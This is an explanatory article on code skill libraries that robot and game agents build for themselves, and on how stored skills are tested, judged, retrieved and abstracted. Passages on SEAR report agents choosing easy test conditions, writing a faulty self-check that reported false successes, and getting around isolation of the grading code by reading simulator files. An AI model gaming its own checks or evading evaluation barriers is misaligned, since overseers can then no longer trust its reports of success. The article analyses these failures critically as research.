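# Skill libraries that agents write for themselves, and the work of reviewing them as they grow

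## What a skill library is and why its code is expected to be reviewable

A skill library is a collection of named programs that an AI agent has written and stored so that its later programs can call them. The agent is a large language model, a neural network trained on text and source code, that controls something such as a game character or a robot arm. Each stored program, or skill, usually does one small job, such as making a stone shovel or putting a block in a bowl. As the collection grows, the agent can take on harder tasks without any change to its network's weights, the numbers set by training. The new abilities are stored as source code, which people can read, and researchers who build skill libraries consider this readability one of the main advantages.

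### Controlling an agent with a program

In 2022, the language models that directed robots mostly picked each next step from a fixed set of trained behaviours supplied by people, according to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026). *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had the model write a short Python program instead. The prompt contained import lines, which listed the functions the model could use, and a few worked examples, each an instruction followed by the code that carries it out. The model was then given a new instruction and wrote code for it in the same way.

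The model could call functions for perception, such as locating the red block, and for control, such as picking up an object and putting it somewhere else. When told to move a red block right in five-centimetre steps while it was to the left of a blue bowl, the model wrote a three-line loop that compared the two positions and moved the block. The prompt contained no example of such a loop.

In simulated tabletop tests with instructions and objects that were not in the prompt, these programs completed 80% of multi-step trials. A planner that worked in plain English completed 64%, and CLIPort, a network trained on 30,000 demonstrations, completed none. CLIPort did better on familiar tasks that required precise placement, at 97% against the programs' 89%.

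Liang and colleagues also let the model call functions that did not exist yet. Their software parsed the generated code and asked the model to write any function that lacked a definition, then did the same for the new function's body. On 37 robotics programming problems, the strongest model passed 95% with this method and 81% when it had to write everything as one flat block. The researchers also thought the layered code was easier to read. They noted that such functions could accumulate, with new programs calling old ones, but they did not build a system to do this.

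### Keeping the program

*VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that builds a skill library for the game Minecraft. Voyager stores a program once a second instance of the model has judged that the task succeeded. It indexes each program by a numerical encoding of its description that places similar texts close together. For each new task, it retrieves the five closest matches and adds them to the prompt. The prompt also includes an instruction to make the new function generic because it "will be reused for building more complex functions".

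To see what the library contributed, Wang and colleagues put the agent in a fresh world with an empty inventory and four unfamiliar tasks. Depending on the task, it needed an average of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting with its library and 26 to 36 without. They ran only three attempts per task, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the agent needed fewer rounds with the library on all four tasks.

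The following year, Tziafas and Kasaei (2024) introduced LRLL, a skill library for robots, in *Lifelong Robot Library Learning*. They objected that Code as Policies defined new functions without control over their reuse. LRLL starts with only the ability to move the arm to a pose, open and close the gripper, and call some vision functions. It adds skills in cycles, partly by turning recurring code into new functions. Li and colleagues report that by 2026, general-purpose coding agents of the kind programmers use on software projects were also writing, testing and repairing robot programs.

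A small invented case shows what storage changes. Suppose that people have given a robot arm four functions: `locate`, which returns an object's position in metres, `move_arm`, `open_gripper` and `close_gripper`. Somebody asks the robot to put a mug away, and the model writes this:

```python
def put_in_box(item):
    """Pick up the named item and drop it in the box."""
    x, y, z = locate(item)
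    open_gripper()
    move_arm(x, y, z)
    close_gripper()
    move_arm(x, y, z + 0.20)
    bx, by, bz = locate("box")
    move_arm(bx, by, bz + 0.20)
    open_gripper()
```

The mug lands in the box and the system stores the function. A week later somebody wants the whole table cleared. The model retrieves `put_in_box` and writes a second function on top of it:

```python
def clear_table(items):
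    """Put each of the listed items in the box."""
    for item in items:
        put_in_box(item)
```

The four functions that people supplied are *primitives*. The two that the model wrote are *skills*, which are stored, reusable units of behaviour, and the agent retrieves them from the *skill library*. `clear_table` is a *caller* of `put_in_box`, and any function that used `clear_table` would be an indirect caller of `put_in_box`. If somebody later changes the height of 0.20 in `put_in_box`, the robot will move differently when it runs any of these callers, even though their own code is unchanged.

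*Incremental review* means inspecting each new or changed skill when it enters the library, without re-examining the rest. A reviewer who approved `put_in_box` last week reads only the few lines of `clear_table` this week and relies on the earlier approval for the older function. This is appealing because the work depends on how much is new rather than on the size of the library. Professional programmers review changes to large codebases in much the same way.

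A more formal definition helps show what such a reviewer has to look for. *SoK*, a survey of skills in language-model agents (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), defines a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R). C is an applicability condition, which takes the current observation and goal and returns 1 if the skill suits them and 0 if not. π is a policy that maps observations and the history so far to the next action or to a call to another skill. T is a termination condition, and R is the interface, which consists of a name, parameters and a return type.

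In `put_in_box`, the interface is the first line and the policy is the body. The function terminates when its last line has run, whether or not anything is in the box. It does not state its applicability condition, so a reader has to work out that the box must be within reach, that the item must survive a drop, and that the gripper should be empty at the start. Jiang and colleagues allow for conditions kept outside the skill, in the software that selects it, but someone who reads only the function will not see them.

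### Skills that are documents

Since late 2025 the word "skill" has had a second common meaning. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), an October post from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, introduced a format in which a skill is a folder of instructions. The agent sees the name and description of every installed skill when it starts, and reads the full instructions only when a task seems to need them. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires the folder to contain one file with a name of up to 64 characters, a description of up to 1,024 characters, and body text in any form, and allows the folder to include scripts.

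A document skill for the kitchen robot might advise it to pick up one item at a time, leave breakable things until last and ask before moving a full cup. This advice is sensible, and parts of it would be awkward to express in code, but it has no effect until a model reads it and decides what to do, and a different model could decide differently. For this reason, Li and colleagues do not count skill documents as programs. Jiang and colleagues use a broader definition, under which a policy may consist of instructions, code, a trained controller or a mixture, and they classify Voyager's skills as code. Robotics has both document and code skills. ASPIRE, a 2026 system in which coding agents debug robot programs, keeps a library of documents that may record what a failure looked like, what fixed it and a sketch of the code.

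Much of the 2026 research on large skill collections concerns documents, but some of its findings should carry over to functions. An agent can retrieve the wrong entry from either kind of library if two descriptions are similar, and either kind can go out of date. A finding that models misread or ignore written advice applies less to `put_in_box`, because the function's body fixes the sequence of calls once the agent has called it. It still applies in part, because the model has to choose the function by its description.

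### The case for reading the code

Wang and colleagues describe Voyager's skills as "temporally extended, interpretable, and compositional". Tziafas and Kasaei likewise call LRLL's policies interpretable, and they present its library as an expandable codebase that the agent writes and verifies itself. Liang and colleagues had made the same argument for single programs, saying that generated plans are interpretable because they are code, which makes them easy to modify and reuse.

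Li and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a robot that must put a moka pot on a stove. After the attempt, a program keeps its explicit logic, whereas a neural policy trained on demonstrations keeps only its weights. If the instruction changes to the left burner, and the available functions can identify that burner, editing the program's target may be enough. If the grasp slips, a record of the calls can show which routine failed, and the agent or a person can revise that routine and run it again from other starting positions. People can also compare a stored program with its previous version, but they can't read a weight matrix in the same way to find which number made the gripper miss the handle.

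LRLL keeps each skill's name and description and can trace which other skills a piece of code depends on, which would help someone reviewing a growing library. Voyager's function names help too, since most people can guess what `craftStoneShovel()` is for.

This is good evidence that people can inspect the code, but weaker evidence that they will understand from it what the agent does. The experiments on Voyager, LRLL and Code as Policies measured items found, tasks completed and unit tests passed. They did not test whether a person could read a stored function and predict what it would do. In these papers, "interpretable" describes only the form in which the agent stores its behaviour.

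A skill can also call functions whose behavior can't be understood by reading code. In the example, `locate` looks like any other function, but in a real system it may be a neural network that finds objects from their names, as in Code as Policies and LRLL. Even the pick-and-place primitive can be a trained network. When Tziafas and Kasaei moved LRLL to a physical robot, the errors they saw came mostly from collisions during movement and from the vision model's misclassifications. Careful reading of the skills would probably have caught few of the misclassifications, because they came from the vision model that the agent's code called.

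In Voyager and LRLL, a reviewer can't use a skill's description as an independent standard for its code, because a language model writes both. Voyager's model writes the description from the finished program, while LRLL's supplies it along with the function.

### What a reviewer might want to know

"Is this library reviewable?" runs together at least three questions, and they can have different answers.

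One question for a reviewer is whether each function does what its description says. For `put_in_box`, a reviewer can read ten lines, run them on a mug and a spoon, and form a fair opinion. Incremental review suits this question best, but answering it still takes more than a scan of the text. Before running a program, Liang and colleagues had their software reject import statements, special variable names and calls that execute further code. Such a filter protects the computer but cannot detect that the arm will drop a wine glass from twenty centimetres.

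A reviewer also has to check whether the functions work together. Suppose the library also holds `wipe_spill`, which mops up a liquid and, as its description says, finishes with the sponge still in the gripper, ready for rinsing. Now the model writes a program that calls `wipe_spill` and then `clear_table`. The gripper opens at the start of `put_in_box`, so the wet sponge drops back onto the table and stays there, because it was not on the list of items. Each function has done exactly what its description says, and a reviewer could have approved each with good reason. The program fails because `wipe_spill` leaves the sponge in the gripper when `clear_table` starts. *Robots That Write Their Own Code* (Liang and Zeng, 2022), Google's own account of Code as Policies, raised a similar concern about the primitives that programs call. It said that safety checks can limit which primitives a program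 may use, but that more work was needed to make sure that "new combinations of known primitives" were equally safe.

The last is whether a person can still predict what the whole will do. Knowing every function in the library is not enough, because the model writes a new program to call them for each request. The skills it is given to work with depend on how closely their descriptions resemble the request. If asked to make room for a laptop, the kitchen robot might retrieve `clear_table` and drop a full cup of coffee in the box, even though every function works correctly. Liang and colleagues conceded that they could not tell in advance whether their own system's response would be correct.

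A skill library can work correctly without being predictable, since it may complete nearly all its tasks in ways that nobody on the staff could have predicted. It can also fail predictably. For example, anyone who has seen the sponge fall once can predict that it will fall again and the table won't get cleared.

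## How a new function is tested before it is stored

Most agents run a new function before they store it, and store it only if the run succeeds. This check is the library's *acceptance test*. The *judge* is whatever decides whether the run succeeded. It may be a rule that reads object positions from a simulator, a check that a model wrote in code, another model that looks at text or images, or a person. Incremental review depends on this test, because a reviewer who sees that `put_in_box` has passed will probably read its ten lines less closely, and whoever approves `clear_table` a week later will rely on the same pass without having seen the run.

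### Voyager's loop

Voyager tests its functions in a loop that needs no people. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that runs the agent, first proposes a task. The prompt for this step sets the goal of discovering as many different things as possible, describes the agent's inventory, surroundings, health and position, and lists the tasks that have succeeded or failed so far. GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript function to carry out the task, using another prompt that includes the retrieved skills.

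Voyager runs the function in the game and collects messages about what went wrong. When an ingredient is missing, the primitives post a message to the game's chat, such as one saying that an iron chestplate needs seven more iron ingots. The JavaScript interpreter reports errors. GPT-4 once tried to craft an acacia axe, which does not exist in Minecraft, and the program stopped with a message that there was no such item. In the next version, GPT-4 made a wooden axe.

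The second instance of GPT-4, which Wang and colleagues call a critic, receives the task and the agent's current state and judges whether the agent has completed the task. If not, it also suggests what to do differently. GPT-4 then tries again with a prompt that includes the old code, the chat messages, any errors and the critic's suggestions. Once the critic approves, Voyager stores the function and gets a new task. After four rounds without approval, Voyager moves on to another task, though it may propose the failed one again later.

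The critic therefore judges a result, and an approved function may have reached that result in a way that no programmer would approve.

When Wang and colleagues removed the critic, the agent discovered 73% fewer items. This drop does not measure how well the critic keeps bad functions out of the library, because the critic also determines when the agent retries a task and when it moves on. Without the critic, the agent cannot tell finished work from unfinished work, so faulty functions may have had little to do with the drop. The result dates from 2023 and comes from a version of GPT-4 that could not see images, so it is weak evidence of how much removing the critic would affect agents built on current models.

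Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the critic was sometimes wrong. For example, it might not recognise spider string in the inventory as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. Such a false rejection wastes some rounds of prompting and may lose a working function. A false acceptance is worse for a library, because later functions may call the faulty one. People took over as critics for building projects such as a house, where success depends on shape, because GPT-4 could not see what the agent had built.

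### What a pass establishes

Suppose `put_in_box` passes its test with the mug. Write s₀ for the state of the kitchen at the start, and J for the judge's verdict, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The pass establishes that

J(run of `put_in_box` from s₀) = 1.

The test of `put_in_box` covers one state, one item and one judge's opinion of the outcome. A future caller needs a much stronger guarantee that, from every state in which it might call the function, the item will end up in the box and nothing else will change in a way that matters.

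Testing a function from more starting states gives stronger evidence that it is reliable. Suppose a function succeeds in all n of its test runs, and those runs start from a random sample of the states in which it will later be used. A function with a failure rate above 1 − 0.05^(1/n) would have less than a 5% chance of passing every run. By that standard, one successful run rules out only failure rates above 95%, ten rule out rates above about 26%, and 25 rule out rates above about 11%.

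It is hard to test a new function on a random sample of situations. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by a different team from Voyager's, agents practised on a physical two-armed robot for up to 12 hours per task. They had to reset the scene themselves after each attempt, and on most tasks practice ended after ten successes in a row. An operator then set up ten new scenes for each finished program. Of the six programs whose practice had ended with ten straight successes, only one succeeded on all ten new scenes, and two succeeded on only four. A program that failed 60% of the time would pass ten random tests in a row about once in 10,000 attempts, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap between practice and the new scenes.

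A better explanation is that the agents chose their own test conditions. When Claude Opus 5 practised pushing a T-shaped block into position, only 10 of its 64 starting positions required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the operator's 10. Another model, Claude Fable 5.1, wrote a program to spell a word with loose letters and limited its reach to 0.49 metres. In practice, the model's method of scrambling the letters never put one more than 0.48 metres from an arm, so the limit was never tested. The operator placed letters beyond the limit in two scenes, and the program failed both, although the arm could have reached 0.56 metres with the gripper tilted by 15 degrees. Someone reading the code might have caught the problem by noticing the constant and asking where it came from.

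A test can also miss side effects, because the judge checks only what it was asked to check. If the question is whether the mug is in the box, the judge will pass a function that knocks a glass off the table on the way to the box or finishes with a sponge in the gripper. Running the function from a thousand starting states would not reveal either fault unless the judge also checked the glass and the gripper.

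A function can also work for the task it was written for and still be a poor choice for reuse. SEAR's agents build their libraries from the best program for each finished task. On a family of 105 simulated tasks in cluttered scenes, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 46.9% of the time with no library, 42.4% with the library it had written itself, and 60.6% with one that Opus 5 had written. GPT-5.6 Sol's own library consisted mostly of recipes for locating particular objects, with few checks on whether a grasp had worked. In the failures that Wang and colleagues inspected, the model reused thresholds and offsets that may have worked in earlier tasks, and kept adjusting them after they failed in the new scene. By contrast, one routine for pinching the rim of a bowl, written because the bowl was wider than the gripper, was reused in 66 later programs.

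### Stricter tests in 2026

Several robot systems now require more than one approved run before storing a new skill. LRLL had already replaced the critic's judgment with code that checks for success, and in LYRA, another robot system, a person accepts new skills. The automated tests of 2026 differ from Voyager's mainly in who repeats the work and how many starting states are tested.

In *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a second agent reproduces each repair. The first agent works on one task and debugs its program on a small set of *seeds*, numbers that fix where the simulator puts the objects and the robot at the start. It works from a detailed record of every perception, planning and control call. In one case, a robot could see a radio on a table but never reached it. The record showed that the planner had rejected each destination for being within about 20 centimetres of the table's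 edge, inside the margin for avoiding collisions. The agent fixed the problem by writing a routine that tried other directions of approach.

The agent then reports the failure, the fix and any pattern that might help elsewhere. A fresh agent, the verifier, receives the proposed entry and attempts the same task on some of the seeds. It marks the entry sound, defective or untested. A coordinating agent checks that the entry uses only permitted functions, and stores it only if the verifier reproduced the success.

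This procedure suits ASPIRE's library because it holds documents rather than functions, and a document that another agent cannot follow is useless however well the original program ran. For a library of functions, the same procedure would mostly test the description, since the verifier writes its own program. The verifier doesn't share the first agent's working history, but it is still less independent than a second human reviewer would be. Lu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the coding agent throughout their main simulation experiments, and two instances of one model can easily make the same mistake.

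Lu and colleagues report that, with a library built on 90 simulated tasks, ASPIRE succeeded on 31% of attempts at unseen, longer tasks, compared with 4% for an earlier coding agent. The comparison covers the whole system, so it does not measure the verifier's contribution separately.

*Skeptic* (2026) points out that ASPIRE's rule does not consider how well the program the repair came from performed, so an agent could reproduce a neat fix from a program that usually failed. *Skeptic* keeps the verifier and adds a condition that the source program must succeed on at least 8 of 15 development seeds. This threshold is still low. A program can fail on seven seeds and pass, and one with a true success rate of only 40% would pass by luck about one time in five.

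*Skill2Real* (He, Ma et al., 2026) divides the work among three instances of a language model. The Proposer writes programs and suggests skills, using only what a physical robot could observe. The Verifier, which has a different job from ASPIRE's, receives the simulator's exact record of what happened and explains failures to the Proposer. Its explanations must refer only to things the robot can observe, so that no skill depends on information that exists only in simulation. The Governor decides what to store. Each candidate update goes through 25 validation runs on seeds not used in training, and the Governor checks completions, failures and *regressions*, which are tasks that used to succeed but fail after the library changes.

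Comparing the updated library with the version before the update is an important addition. It can catch a new skill that works on its own task but worsens performance on another, at least if the other task is among the 25 runs. *RoboBridge* (2026) similarly runs the candidate and current versions of a skill on designated validation episodes. It records the proposed change, the evidence and the decision, so a person who reviews the change later can see the results the candidate had to beat.

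The best evidence that the Governor helps comes from simulation. With all three roles in place, 56.3% of attempts on 20 unseen long tasks succeeded using the final library. The figure was 43.0% without the Governor's validation and 39.0% without the Verifier. He and colleagues gave the versions with and without validation the same number of training runs, so the full system used more simulation because of its additional validation runs. Even so, a gain of 13 percentage points from rejecting some updates suggests that a good share of the Proposer's updates were unhelpful or harmful.

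On a physical robot arm, mean completion over four tasks rose from 27.50% when the model had no learned skills to 78.75% when the same model had all of them, with 20 trials per task under each condition. This shows that skills tested in simulation were useful on real hardware, but not how useful skills that had passed a weaker test would have been. In the drawer task, where the robot had to open a drawer, put something in and close it, completion rose from zero to only 50%, so half of the real attempts still failed with skills that had passed in simulation.

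### When the judge is wrong

All these tests rely on the judge's verdict being correct. In simulation, the judge is often a rule that reads exact positions, so there is little doubt about where objects are, but it can still be the wrong rule for the task. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed episodes from OpenRUA, a 2026 study of robot coding agents. In about a quarter of those episodes, the success rule contradicted the instruction or required something the instruction had not mentioned.

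Exact positions aren't available on a physical robot, so many systems ask a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to judge from a recording whether an attempt succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. It scored each model by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the shares of successes and failures it identifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.50, as does calling every attempt a success. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77.

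The models judged outcomes well when they could tell the result from which object had moved, but badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks of this kind. Most of the judges that other researchers had trained specifically to detect failures did worse than general models, and one labeled 58 of 60 recordings as failures.

For a skill library, the direction of a judge's errors matters as much as their number. When Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of Gemma 4, the strongest open model in their test, they found that it tended to assume success unless the recording proved otherwise. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl and the bowl stays empty, but Gemma 4's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside. Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge overall, caught 12 failures in a set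 of 30 recordings that were all failures, and 17 in another run for a different experiment. The set is small and the two counts differ a good deal, but the model passed a large share of the failures in both runs.

The test did not include the newest models that drive ASPIRE, Skill2Real and SEAR, and those may judge better. Longer reasoning alone looks unlikely to fix the problem, since Gemma 4's wrong answers involved more reasoning than its right ones. Cropping the recording to the part that settled the outcome helped a little, by about two points for Gemini 3 Flash.

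SEAR documents what happens when such an error enters an agent's memory. The agents in one part of the study had no judge and had to build their own. In one run, Opus 5 wrote a check for whether the robot had placed an object correctly and calibrated it on sixteen attempts. Only three of them were failures, and in all three the object had not moved, so the check apparently learned to detect movement rather than correct placement. It later reported success on 699 attempts, and 91% of those reports were wrong. The agent also used the verdict to decide when to stop, so 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. It saved the verdict in its memory as a fact, and every later session started from it.

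That run finished with a success rate of 4.6%. Two other runs with the same set-up but without this check reached 15.5% and 23.6%. Repeated runs in the study sometimes differed by 20 points for no clear reason, so the false check may not explain the whole gap. But the mechanism is fairly clear from the record, since no step required the agent to test a saved belief again.

Checks that an agent writes for itself are also code that needs review. *DexAgent* (2026) describes a system for robot hands that stores its checks in the same library as its skills, as ordinary Python functions, and makes a new copy whenever it improves a skill or a check. Approving a change to a check changes what the library will accept from then on, so an edit of a few lines can matter much more than its length suggests.

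If agents can see how a judge works, they can also learn to satisfy it without doing the task. To prevent this, the researchers kept the final test scenes and the grading code in a separate container in the main SEAR experiments. Agents still found ways around the barrier, such as reading object shapes from the simulator's files.

### From wrong verdicts to bad skills

A judge's error rate is not the same as the share of bad skills in the library. The share also depends on how many bad candidates arrive. Let b be the share of candidates that are bad, meaning that they would fail a careful independent check of the same task. Let a be the share of bad candidates that the judge accepts, and g the share of good candidates that it accepts. Then

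share of stored skills that are bad = ab / (ab + g(1 − b)).

Suppose 30 of 100 candidate skills are bad, and a judge accepts 94% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. This judge has the bias towards success that Navasardyan and colleagues describe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the 94% of good skills it accepts and the 60% of bad ones it rejects, is 0.77, the same as the best score on FailBench. It accepts about 66 good skills and 12 bad ones, so about 15% of the skills that enter the library are bad.

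Suppose the agent moves on to harder tasks and 70 of its 100 candidates are bad. The same judge accepts 28 bad candidates and 28 good ones, so half of the functions it accepts for storage are bad. The table gives the result for three hypothetical judges.

| Judge | Accepts good candidates | Accepts bad candidates | Bad share of library if 30% of candidates are bad | Bad share of library if 70% of candidates are bad |
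|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy 0.77, errors evenly split | 77% | 23% | 11% | 41% |
| Balanced accuracy 0.77, leans towards success | 94% | 40% | 15% | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy 0.60, as on assembly tasks | 75% | 55% | 24% | 63% |

The effect of difficulty is a problem for a growing library, because an agent that keeps adding skills keeps attempting tasks at the edge of its ability. A judge that worked well on the early, easy skills can later admit mostly bad ones, even though the judge itself hasn't changed. If only one attempt in twenty succeeds, a judge that accepts every success and half of the failures will be wrong in about 90% of its acceptances, which makes SEAR's figure of 91% less surprising.

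Repair loops make it more likely that the judge will accept a failed attempt. Voyager allows four rounds per task, and the judge can err in each one. If the model cannot do the task, and the judge accepts a failure 40% of the time independently in each round, the chance that it accepts one within four rounds is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. Voyager's critic presumably had a lower error rate than the judges in FailBench, since its job was easier: it could read an inventory in text. The judge's errors are also less independent across rounds than this calculation assumes. Still, an agent that revises until it gets approval will tend to produce failures that the judge doesn't catch, without intending to deceive anyone.

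A second opinion helps if it is independent of the first. In the example with 30 bad candidates, requiring two independent approvals from the more lenient judge cuts the share of bad functions among those approved from 15% to 7%. It also raises the share of good candidates rejected from 6% to 12%. The benefit may be smaller with real judges. Navasardyan and colleagues took a majority vote of their three strongest models and scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best of the three alone. Repeating a run doesn't expose a systematic error. The check in SEAR that counted movement as success would have approved a moved object every time, even over 25 runs.

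This arithmetic counts a skill as bad only if it fails its own task. It leaves out skills that do their task but damage something else, and the number of those can't be calculated from a and g.

The share of bad skills in a real library is unknown. Li and colleagues found no study that measures how many accepted changes later fail an independent check. They also list five things that papers in this field rarely report: the judge's error rate, cost, variation between runs, whether the agent could see the judge, and how well results in simulation match results on a physical robot. Researchers could measure the share of bad skills with existing technology by taking a random sample of stored skills, running them from starting states that the agent had not chosen, and having people judge the outcomes.

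*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that use software rather than robots. It tests an agent's updates to itself before committing them, and reports how often the updates are harmful. The risk of a harmful update was lower for coding and mathematics exercises, where a program can check the answer exactly. It stayed high for repairs to large software projects, which the paper attributes to how much each change depends on the code around it. A skill library in which new functions call old ones is more like those projects than the exercises.

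## How stored functions are reused, combined and rewritten

A function that has passed its acceptance test has no effect until a later program calls it. The agent first has to find it in the library, and the model then has to decide to use it. Some agents also revise their stored code by turning repeated passages into new functions or editing old ones. Any of these steps can change what the robot does after a reviewer has approved the functions individually.

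### Finding a stored function

A growing library soon holds more code than a prompt can usefully contain, so agents usually show the model only a few skills at a time. The common method compares descriptions and ignores the code. An *embedding model*, which is a neural network, turns each description into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. To compare a request's vector q with a description's vector d, the software computes the cosine of the angle between them:

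cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The skills with the highest scores go into the prompt.

In Voyager, GPT-3.5, which cost a fifteenth as much as GPT-4, writes the descriptions of stored programs and drafts a general suggestion for each new task. Voyager combines that suggestion with the latest feedback from the game, searches the library with the result, and gives GPT-4 the five programs whose descriptions match most closely. The functions GPT-4 sees therefore depend on a weaker model's summaries of the code.

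If the description of `put_in_box` were "Put the named item away safely", it would score well against a request to put away the wine glasses. The model would then find the function in its prompt, described as safe despite the 20-centimetre drop, though it might still notice the height in the code. If the description were instead "Put the mug in the box", the function might not appear for a request to tidy the spoons, and the model would write the same thing again. Voyager's acceptance test would catch neither mistake, because the critic judges the run without seeing the description.

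The five programs with the closest descriptions may also call functions that are missing from the prompt. If the kitchen robot's prompt contains `clear_table` but not `put_in_box`, it shows a harmless-looking loop over a list of items, with no indication that the items are dropped.

A shortlist of five skills covers half of a library of ten but only 0.5% of a library of a thousand, so a new skill can crowd out an old one whose code and description haven't changed. *Skill++* (2026) measures this effect. Most of the selection errors it found occurred because a similar new skill replaced the one the task required, or because generic and redundant skills filled the shortlist. It tests rewriting each new skill's name and description after comparing them with those of similar older skills. Spelling out the differences cut substitution errors by 27 percentage points when it was the only change,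 and clearer names cut them by 14.5. Stating what a skill is not meant for cut crowding by 14 points. A reviewer can't judge any of this from the new description alone, because the problem is how closely it resembles descriptions that were already approved.

A library can also take into account how well each skill has worked. The robot library in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) counts each skill's uses and successes, and favours verified skills according to a Wilson bound, a cautious estimate of the true success rate that allows for small samples. At the usual 95% confidence level, three successes in three uses give a lower bound of only 44%, while thirty in thirty give 89%. The library also hides deprecated skills and rejects new functions that duplicate existing ones.

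### What Voyager gained from its library

There is some evidence that retrieval helped Voyager, but it is weak. Minecraft's tools come in levels, from wood through stone and iron to diamond. With its library, the agent took an average of 6 rounds of prompting to reach wooden tools, 11 to reach stone and 21 to reach iron, compared with 7, 9 and 29 without it. Wang and colleagues ran each version three times, and results varied enough between runs that chance could explain these differences. One run with the library reached diamond tools within the 160-round limit, and none did without it. The agent without a library also tended to stop discovering new items later in a run, which fits the idea that stored functions matter more as tasks get harder.

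On the four unfamiliar tasks in a new world, Voyager needed between 6 and 17 fewer rounds on average with its library than without it. The version without the library still completed 11 of its 12 attempts, so the library mostly made the agent faster at things it could already do.

Wang and colleagues also gave Voyager's library to AutoGPT, a program that splits a goal into smaller goals and pursues each one. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts at these tasks without the library and completed four of 12 with it: one of three at a diamond pickaxe, one of three at a golden sword, two of three at a compass and none of three at a lava bucket. If the library made no difference, there would be about a one in twenty chance that all four successes fell among the attempts that used it. Both agents used GPT-4, so this experiment does not show that a different model can use the functions. SEAR's later finding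 that GPT-5.6 Sol did better with a library written by Opus 5 than with its own is stronger evidence of that.

### How LRLL turns repeated code into functions

Voyager stores each program more or less as the model wrote it, while LRLL builds functions from what its programs have in common. LRLL alternates between a *wake* phase, in which it gathers experience, and a *sleep* phase, in which it reorganises its code.

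A person starts the cycle with a few demonstrations and some hints about what to practise. Each demonstration consists of an instruction, a program that carries it out, and code that checks whether the program worked. A language model then proposes new tasks for the simulator. Some vary a demonstration, for example by changing a colour or direction, and others combine several.

For each proposed task, the model writes the program in one call and the success check in another. The check can read exact object positions from the simulator. LRLL stores each task that passes in a memory of worked examples, and also stores it with the simulator's starting state in a *replay buffer*.

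In the sleep phase, software converts each successful program into an *abstract syntax tree*, a diagram of its grammatical structure, and groups programs whose trees match when names and constants are ignored. Suppose the kitchen robot has written one program that puts a mug in the box from 20 centimetres up, and another that puts a spoon in the drawer from 5 centimetres. If the steps are otherwise the same, the two programs fall into one group. The model reads the group and writes a single function in which the differences have become parameters:

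```python
def put_in(item, container, height):
    """Pick up the named item and release it over the container."""
    x, y, z = locate(item)
    open_gripper()
    move_arm(x, y, z)
    close_gripper()
    move_arm(x, y, z + height)
    cx, cy, cz = locate(container)
    move_arm(cx, cy, cz + height)
    open_gripper()
```

This step is *abstraction*. In another round, the model looks for routine code that the new functions share and moves it into separate functions. It also writes each function's description. The resulting functions are more general than anything the robot has run. For example, a caller can now use `put_in` to release an egg from half a metre above the sink, although the function is based only on experience with a mug and a spoon.

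The model next rewrites the original demonstrations so that they call the new functions. LRLL then replays the whole wake phase, starting with only those rewritten demonstrations. If the agent fails a task it completed earlier, LRLL rewrites the program that worked to use the new functions and adds it to the memory as an example. By the end, the memory should hold close to the fewest examples needed to reproduce the earlier performance. Tziafas and Kasaei report an eightfold reduction in the storage needed for the examples' embeddings.

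Retrieval also works differently from Voyager's. LRLL searches its memory for examples with similar instructions, and the prompt offers the model the functions that those examples use. It picks the examples one at a time and avoids near-duplicates by choosing the example i that maximises

λ cos(zᵢ, z_q) − (1 − λ) max_{j∈S} cos(zᵢ, zⱼ).

Here z_q is the vector of the new instruction, zᵢ and zⱼ are the vectors of stored instructions, S is the set of examples already picked, and λ sets the balance between relevance and variety. A function that no retrieved example uses is left out of the prompt, however good its description is.

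Tziafas and Kasaei measured what abstraction adds by comparing the full system with a version that explored and retrieved examples but never wrote new functions. *Forward transfer* is success on new combinations of the current cycle's tasks with earlier ones, and *backward transfer* is success on the previous cycle's combinations. The full system averaged 88.1% forward and 93.5% backward, compared with 80.6% and 89.6% without abstraction. A version that abstracted straight from the demonstrations, without exploring, scored 51.3% and 50.5%. With one example of each task, the model usually wrote one function per instruction and generalised very little.

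These averages make the benefit of abstraction look more certain than it is. The full system's four forward scores (100%, 80%, 94% and 70.2%) average 86.1%, not the published 88.1%, which cuts the forward gain from 7.5 points to about 5.5. The backward comparison adds almost no evidence, because in both versions every backward score after the first cycle exactly matches the forward score from the cycle before. The backward gain of 3.9 points is the third cycle's forward advantage, 94% against 78.4%, counted a second time. In this 2024 experiment with GPT-3.5, abstraction made no difference in the first two cycles and helped in the last two.

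The published algorithm has some consequences for anyone who has to review the library. Its update rule is

Lₜ₊₁ = Lₜ ∪ {new functions},

where Lₜ is the library in cycle t. This rule adds functions and never changes or removes one. That protects existing callers, because the code they depend on stays the same. It also means that `put_in_box` remains in the library after `put_in` has made it unnecessary, and that a faulty function stays available.

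When a replayed task fails, LRLL stores an example program for the task instead of repairing the function. Suppose `put_in` drops spoons beside the drawer because the model mixed up two heights. The stored example puts a spoon in the drawer correctly, and the model can copy it next time. The task may well succeed again, but `put_in` is still faulty, and a request for a fork may not retrieve the spoon example. A reviewer would have to read the examples as well as the functions to know what the robot will do.

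The replay buffer starts empty in each new cycle, so replay in the fourth cycle repeats only fourth-cycle tasks. It can't show whether a new function or example has led the model away from a program that worked for a first-cycle task. The backward-transfer test goes back only one cycle further.

### Choosing functions by length

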